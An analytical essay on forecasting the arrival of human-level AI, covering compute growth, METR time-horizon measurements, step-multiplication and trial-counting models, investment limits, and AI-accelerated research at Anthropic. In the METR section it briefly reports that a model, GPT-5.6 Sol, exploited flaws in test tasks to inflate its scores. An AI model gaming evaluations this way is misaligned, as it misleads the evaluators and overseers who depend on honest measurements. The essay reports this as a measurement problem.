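If physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same speed, progress would continue at roughly half its current pace, since each now contributes about half the gain. But methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

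At the current pace of growth, the dates when effective compute reaches the lowest and highest anchors in the table are ten years apart. If growth halves after 2030, the early date stays the same but the late one becomes eight years later, so they are 18 years apart. If growth halves immediately, both dates become later and are 20 years apart. If growth stops completely, there would be no late dates, because effective compute would never reach the higher anchors.

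How much a shortage of power or chips in the 2030s would change a forecast therefore depends on how much computing the forecaster thinks AI needs. A forecaster who expects 10³¹ operations to be enough can almost ignore a shortage, while one who expects 10³⁸ has to forecast the construction of power stations and memory factories as well as progress in AI. The second forecaster should extend the late end of the range to allow for errors in both.

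## Techniques: whether present methods are enough

The dates in the last table are based on the assumption that human-level AI will arrive once a training run uses enough effective compute. That assumption is true only if present methods can produce human-level AI. Today's leading systems are large neural networks. Developers train them to predict text, then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts.

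If present methods are enough, a forecaster can get a date by extending current trends. If an essential idea is missing, the date depends on when somebody thinks of it, and even the people closest to an invention may misjudge its timing. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.

### A forecast with two humps

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that present methods are enough. If they are, she expects human-level AI between 2027 and 2034, most likely in 2029. She gives a 40% chance that an idea is missing. In that case, she thinks researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year and would then need ten years to build a human-level system around it. The ten years are a guess, but the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about as long to develop. The first paper on it appeared in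 2017, and nine years later systems built on it could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The table combines the two cases, using these weights.

| Years | Points from present methods | Points from a missing idea | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 2029–2030 | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 2031–2032 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2033–2034 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2035–2036 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
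| 2037–2046 | 0 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2047–2056 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2057–2076 | 0 | 9 | Under 0.5 |
| After 2076 | 0 | 5 | – |

The distribution has a tall, narrow hump around 2029 and a second one that starts in 2037, is about an eighth as high and lasts for decades. The two empty years between them come from assuming that development takes exactly ten years. If it could take anywhere from five to fifteen years, there would be a dip instead of a gap.

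The weights matter much more to the median than to the early dates.

| Chance that present methods are enough | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 | Mid-2050 |
| 60% | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2032 | End of 2063 |
| 40% | Early 2029 | Mid-2040 | End of 2071 |

Two people could agree on every trend and still give medians eight years apart because one puts a 60% chance on present methods being enough and the other 40%. At exactly 50%, the median could be any date from the end of 2034 to the end of 2036, a period when arrival is impossible in this model. A forecaster with a two-humped probability distribution like this should publish the weight and both humps, because her median may fall at a time when she thinks arrival is very unlikely. The date by which arrival has a 10% chance moves by less than a year, so preparations for early arrival don't have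 to wait for agreement about methods.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

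METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours count as four. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures:

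chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes k about 0.6. With so shallow a curve, the model is also predicted to succeed on one in five tasks of 123 hours, about three working weeks, but the longest tasks in the test took people only about 30 hours.

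The first two rows below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The rest are METR's data as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
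| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR then ran short of difficult tasks and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) estimates that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

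The doubling time depends on the period measured. In a January update, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, from 2019 to 2025. For models since 2023 alone, it doubled every 131 days, and for those since 2024, every 89 days. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly, since doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

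The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks and 89 days on the newer one. AI Futures Project's two main forecasters still lowered their estimates of the current doubling time in response to the new figures. Both had estimated five and a half months; one now estimates four months and the other four and a half.

### From a week to a month

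A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, four times a 40-hour week, so the horizon has to double twice to go from a week to a month. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, counting from Astra's release in early September 2026, it would reach a month in April 2027. At the older pace of 196 days per doubling, it would get there in September 2027. In April 2026 Lee, assuming a doubling every six or seven months, expected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028, but week-long tasks have already arrived.

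The answer depends a good deal on the starting point. METR's 80% horizons have been four to ten times shorter than its 50% ones, so the second row of the table assumes that Astra's 80% horizon is a sixth of a week. The last two rows use data from real work at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. From OpenAI's data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

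| Starting point | Doublings to 160 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 40 hours | 2 | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 6.7 hours | 4.6 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| OpenAI's own work, 50% success: 2.5 hours | 6 | August 2028 | January 2030 |
| OpenAI's own work, 80% success: 16 minutes | 9.2 | July 2029 | September 2031 |

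All eight dates extend a steady trend to a month-long task, yet they span more than four years. They also rest on several assumptions:

- The horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate.
- The human times for long tasks are about right.
- The AI's successes are genuine.
- Progress on tasks that software can score carries over to other work.
- A machine that can do a month-long task is close to the threshold the forecaster cares about.

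METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. It could not usefully fit a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks like steady doubling. One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers could increase reinforcement learning's share of training compute very quickly only while that share was small. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after studying Anthropic's internal data, saw no evidence of major obstacles in methods, compute or data over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in that conclusion.

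METR's human completion times are a weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs. With so few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's result from about 14 hours to eight or 20. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample.

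Cheating may be the most serious technical problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, exploited flaws in the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart, so the scoring rule alone could shift an extrapolation by about a year and a half.

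### From test tasks to real work

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate has nothing to do with reliability, and that software tasks have little to do with general intelligence. METR accepts the second point. It found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from attaching tools, such as programs that check the model's code, rather than from larger models. The source of the gain matters less to a forecaster, who wants to know what the whole system can do, unless developers run out of such tools to add.

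The test tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks. Those models are now nearly two years old, but Naam's comparison for late 2026 also shows a gap, with 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. Part of this gap arises because METR compares the AI with somebody new to the project. An expert who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

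If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would only delay the dates by about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the doubling time on the tests is the wrong one to extrapolate. OpenAI's figures are still consistent with fairly fast growth. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. A doubling every seven months is close to METR's historical pace and about half as fast as its latest one.

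Progress has been slowest where nobody can score the result automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added some tasks of this kind to METR's tests, including designing new AI evaluations that METR's staff could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time.

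The last assumption is the hardest to test, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to human-level AI. Lifland and colleagues responded in August by forecasting from two other trends, the speed-up AI gives to programmers and AI companies' revenue. All three forecasts gave similar dates for when AI would replace a company's programmers. This agreement justifies slightly more confidence in the dates for programming, but all three forecasts assume that present methods are enough.

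### How fast methods improve

Time horizons measure the results of better hardware and better methods together. To forecast them separately, researchers estimate algorithmic progress by asking how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same score. It then enters the forecast as a multiplier:

effective compute = physical compute × improvement in methods

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of such gains. They started from a published estimate that methods had improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which is less than a steady halving every eight months would give. They removed well-known innovations from small models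 one at a time and could account for less than a factor of ten. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of ten.

Most of the rest depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grows as training runs get larger. Once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

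Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a run of 10²⁰ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in size. At 10²⁶ operations it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 128. On a chart of past progress, these growing savings would look like a steady stream of new ideas, but they would stop growing if a company stopped enlarging its runs. The part of effective compute that comes from better methods therefore depends partly on growth in physical compute. If shortages of power or chips stopped that growth, total progress could fall to well under half its current pace.

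The finding also makes the forecaster's two cases less distinct. If most of eleven years' progress depended on one invention, even the trend-based forecast assumes that someone will occasionally make another like it.

### The abilities said to be missing

People who think an idea is missing usually name an ability that present systems lack. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that the main gap is learning on the job. An employee becomes useful over months by noticing mistakes and picking up how the organisation works, but a language model starts each session without what it learned in the last one. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner.

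Time horizons can't settle this objection. METR compares AI with people who know little about the project, such as new employees, so its test leaves out most of what Patel says is missing. An AI with a month-long time horizon would do as well as a freelancer in their first month on a project, but it might be no better in its sixth month.

Demis Hassabis's list of continual learning, better memory and consistent reasoning overlaps with Patel's. The evidence on memory has changed most this year. Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles once it ran with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. At least for short puzzles, engineers could fix poor memory with software around the model, without a new kind of network. Nobody has shown that this works for skills that a worker builds up over a year.

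The puzzles come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who has long argued that high scores can reflect memorised patterns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and his ARC tests give people and machines problems they have never practised. Astra's score counters the strong version of his objection, that language models can't deal with unfamiliar problems at all, but his objection about efficiency remains because the models still need thousands of times as much text as a child does.

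Yann LeCun thinks a system that learns mainly from text can't properly understand the physical world or plan in it. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", networks that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. He has also argued that a model writing one word at a time must eventually make an error it can't recover from. If each step has a small chance e of such an error, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If e is 5%, a model would finish twenty steps correctly only 36% of the time.

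The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from mistakes. Without correcting any, a model would need a 99.93% chance of getting each step right to finish a thousand-step task half the time. AI agents now complete tasks that take people days, partly by testing their work, finding errors and trying again. This is strong evidence against the argument in programming, where errors show up quickly, but weaker evidence against it in work where a mistake may stay hidden for months. LeCun's point about the physical world holds, as robots still fail at most household tasks.

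Models can reliably complete longer tasks than before, but they have not become much more dependable relative to what they can sometimes do. The 80% horizon of the best model METR had tested rose from 49 minutes in November 2025 to about three hours in April 2026, but it remained several times shorter than the 50% horizon. Some failures also recurred on every attempt, so running the model again would not have helped. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

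Closing a gap in what models can do doesn't always require a new idea. Researchers once listed multistep reasoning as something language models lacked, and developers supplied much of it by applying reinforcement learning to models they already had. Forecasters should therefore check whether each remaining gap has been narrowing as models improve. The gaps in memory and in solving unfamiliar puzzles have been. The gap in judgement shows early signs of narrowing, and the gap in learning on the job shows the least sign of it.

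The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025. Most respondents (76%) thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The 76% figure is the share of respondents who doubted scaling, so it shouldn't be used as the probability that an idea is missing. If the doubters each gave scaling a 30% chance and everyone else gave it 80%, the average would be 42%. The question was also about scaling current approaches, and developers have changed their approaches since. Someone who ticked "unlikely" might have thought that bigger models plus several years of ordinary improvements would succeed, which belongs in the first hump. The survey also came before almost all the results described here. It is still good evidence that only a minority of researchers were confident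 in present methods, and a forecaster who is confident in them now has reason to say which later results persuaded her.

### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters list everything that has to happen. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) set a demanding threshold. The AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and must already be in large-scale use. They gave each of ten steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

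| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay prompted by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
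| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% |

None of the ten steps looks hopeless on its own, but multiplying their probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. Even ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%.

The usual objection is that the steps aren't independent, because if one succeeds, others probably will too. Suppose there are five steps and two possible worlds. In the fast world, which has a 40% chance, each step is 90% likely. In the slow world, each is 15% likely. Averaged over both worlds, every step has a 45% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 1.8%. The true chance that all five succeed is 23.6%, nearly all of it from the fast world.

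Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one takes account of the earlier successes. If the first step succeeds, the fast world becomes 80% likely, so the second step's chance rises to 75%. The five probabilities are then 45%, 75%, 87%, 89% and 90%, and their product is 23.6%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that the steps are linked and say their figures already allow for this. They raised their estimates for building chip factories and power stations on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and lowered those for avoiding war and regulation, since governments might react violently to powerful AI. They may still not have raised their estimates enough. If researchers had invented AI that learned faster than people, it could help to make itself cheaper and to design robots, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to do little for the energy efficiency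 of chips.

The paper's 16% chance that running costs fall far enough also depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was probably enough. But raising that 16% to 80% would lift the paper's total only to 2%, and even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would hold it to about 10%. The low total therefore comes as much from the steps on robots, factories, regulation and war as from doubts about techniques. A forecast of AI that can do intellectual work inside one company's data centre needs few of those later steps. The paper's figures give the first two steps, which cover the missing ideas, a 24% chance by 2043, sixty times its total of 0.4%.

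## Effort: money, researchers and AI doing the research

Only a few dozen people worked on AI in the late 1950s, while many thousands do now, with far better computers. If finding ideas depends on how much work is done, one recent year may count for more than all of the 1960s. A forecaster who gives researchers the same 5% chance of finding a missing idea every year ignores this difference. Some forecasters therefore count effort, meaning the money, researchers and compute that go into AI, and estimate how fast it will accumulate.

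### Counting attempts

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast the arrival of AGI from effort alone. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, and who has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

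He treats each unit of effort as a trial that might produce AGI. The simplest way to estimate the chance of success is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of succeeding. If each trial is a calendar year, there had been 64 failures by 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, since monthly trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

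Davidson replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, his judgement of how likely AGI was to arrive in the first year of trying. If that probability is 1 in N, then in the version he prefers, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1 ÷ (N + n)

His central value for N is 300. He chose it by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement, including 11 major advances in science and technology that took a median of 75 years. He calls all these comparisons weak and favours a range for N from 100 to 1,000.

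After 64 failures, the formula gives a chance of 1 in 364 for the next year. AGI misses 2036 only if sixteen trials in a row fail, which has a probability of

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%. Another six failures, up to the end of 2026, lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370, which is still more than four fifths of what it was in 1956. Seventy years of failure count for little when the starting chance was so small. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI much less than 5% by 2036 can't be relying mainly on those failures. They must also think that AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years before anyone started.

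Counting trials in calendar years leaves out the growth in effort. When Davidson measures effort by researchers or compute instead, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total so far, so a hundred extra researchers count for much more in a small field than in a large one. In an invented example, effort has doubled 21 times in 70 years, and the forecaster gave the first doubling a 1 in 30 chance of producing AGI. After those 21 doublings without AGI, the next has a 1 in 51 chance.

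| Pace from 2027 to 2036 | Doublings | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One every 3⅓ years, as before | 3 | 6% |
| One a year | 10 | 17% |
| Two a year | 20 | 29% |

The past is the same in every row, but the chance of AGI by 2036 varies almost fivefold depending on how fast effort grows. Davidson's own figures also vary. On his central assumptions, the chance by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% for researchers' work and 15% for compute. It reaches 28% if he counts compute, uses a high first-trial probability and starts the count in 2000, around when computers as powerful as a brain became affordable.

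He then averaged the different versions, giving more weight to those in which the long failure to build AGI was unsurprising, and allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

The method leaves out all evidence of how good AI has become. The person in isolation has never heard of ChatGPT, or of AI agents that can finish a week's work. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. In 2026, though, someone who includes this evidence will usually get a much higher figure. The method also can't represent a belief that AGI will probably come in one particular period, because it spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials. I think its main use now is as a check on the argument that AGI must be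 far off because people have already tried for seventy years.

### Money and researchers

Investment is growing quickly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Until July, it had planned to spend $190 billion. Its total capital spending in 2025 was about $91 billion.

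Revenue helps to pay for this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covered, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Growth sped up mostly because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had been growing three- or fourfold.

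Nobody publishes a reliable count of AI researchers, but the number of papers they write gives a rough idea of how fast the field is growing. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025, or roughly 18% more each year. This measure is imperfect because companies now keep much of their best work secret and AI makes papers easier to write. Still, the number of human researchers has probably grown far more slowly than training compute, which has been more than tripling every year.

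### Whether the growth can outlast 2030

Benjamin Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that effort can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond the end of the decade. Recent progress has come from rapid increases in compute and in research on methods. Each further step needs several times as much money and more chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which run into limits at around the same time. By the end of the decade, either AI will be good enough to do much of the research and pay for its own growth, or progress will slow and human-level AI will take much longer to arrive.

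Alphabet's spending shows how soon such a limit could arrive. If it doubled every year from $205 billion, it would reach about $3.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the American economy's present output. Davidson's later work for Open Philanthropy includes a similar slowdown. If AI did none of the research, he expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow at first by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. That rate would fall to about 0.4 once companies could no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single run.

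If growth in effective compute slows, a forecast gives each year before the slowdown a higher probability than each year after it, and spreads the remaining probability over many later years. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs between zero and twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until the end of 2030, and more slowly after that.

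| | Growth continues at one order a year | Growth falls to a quarter of an order a year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| Median date | End of 2032 | End of 2038 |
| 90% date | Autumn 2037 | Early 2058 |

Human-level AI has about an 8% chance of arriving in each year up to 2030. After that, the slowdown reduces the chance to about 2% a year. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2031, a forecaster who accepts Todd's argument should therefore not only rule out the years that have passed but also expect a much lower chance of arrival in each year of the following decade.

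Fast-growing revenue could pay for more compute after 2030, but this would mostly change when the limit arrives, because revenue can't grow eightfold a year for long either. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $100 billion a year in July 2026, and two more years of eightfold growth would take it to $6.4 trillion a year. Either the growth slows, or AI is already earning a large share of the world's income, which would meet some definitions of transformative AI.

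Forecasters also disagree about whether progress depends on the growth of effort or on its level. If every year of a researcher's time has the same chance of producing the missing idea, a workforce that stopped growing in 2030 would still be far more likely to find it in any given year than the small field of the 1960s was. Davidson's percentage method implies that the chance falls each year if effort stays constant. The history of computer chips gives his view some support. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research might not follow the same pattern, especially if progress depends on one new idea rather than thousands of small improvements.

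The most important objection is that AI may be able to do the research instead of people. Todd's argument already allows for this possibility, and it is why he expects either a fast outcome or a slow one and thinks anything in between is unlikely.

### When AI does the research

If AI can do AI research, a feedback loop is possible. Better AI does more of the research, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the improved AI does more still. This is called recursive self-improvement. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

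Suppose a company's first improvement to its AI takes 12 months and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. If every improvement also triples the amount of research the company can do in a month, the second takes 8 months and the third just over 5. All the improvements together would take no more than three years, however many there were. If every improvement raises the company's monthly research by only half, the second takes 16 months and the third more than 21, so progress keeps slowing down even though AI is helping. In practice, the fast case would end when the company ran short of chips or of ways to improve the AI.

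Anthropic has published measurements of how much AI is helping to build AI. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production systems in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In one experiment, Claude agents worked for a total of over 800 hours on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and came close to solving the problem completely. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, though people chose the problem for the agents.

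Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR works out what would happen if other work were a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half thinking, meeting colleagues and waiting for results, and every project needs both in the same proportion. If coding took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. Since Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much, they must also be using code differently, perhaps by testing many ideas they would once have dropped. Such tests are worth something, but probably less each than the ones people chose when coding took longer.

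In the Open Philanthropy work, Davidson estimated how much the loop matters over a longer period. He simulated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that this transition needed four more orders of magnitude of effective compute, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. In his best-guess scenario, it took about 12 years with human effort alone and about five when the AI systems also sped up research and the economy. Varying all the assumptions gave a median of about three years and an 80% interval from under one year to twelve and a half. The simulation leaves out several kinds of delay and treats compute and methods as the only inputs, so a shortage of good training data could make the transition longer.

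### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the same loop inside a leading AI company. The company's effective compute determines its AI's programming ability and *research taste*, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. These abilities determine how fast the company improves its methods, and better methods raise its effective compute for the next round. In August, the group added a delay because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better methods. The delay made very sudden jumps less likely.

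The model's first threshold is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, meets a similar standard for research. The company would rather have these AI researchers and no people than the best human team in the world and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, comes after that and is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

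The group originally used time horizons to find the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The method that Lifland and colleagues now like best uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

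In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one of his numbers.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
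|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the date by only four months. Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put today's uplift at about 4.

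The doubling time comes largely from the same employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model was above the usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to give weight to researchers who expected slower growth. The doubling time is still about right if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, but it is too short if they have started exaggerating more.

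METR has criticised surveys like these. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was of little use as evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. A better estimate needs measurements of what the company produced.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

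The closest outside look at such measurements is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined a great deal of internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of methods, spending on AI agents and the results of staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

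METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's score on it has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

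That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent growth look too fast, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. thezvi accepts that, on the released models alone, someone could reasonably see one jump this spring and no lasting change in pace.

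METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, with considerable uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. AI contributes mainly as an assistant to people. It could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

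From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as normal. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the normal pace of 1, and adding 80% of that 0.9 back to 1 gives about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true pace is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

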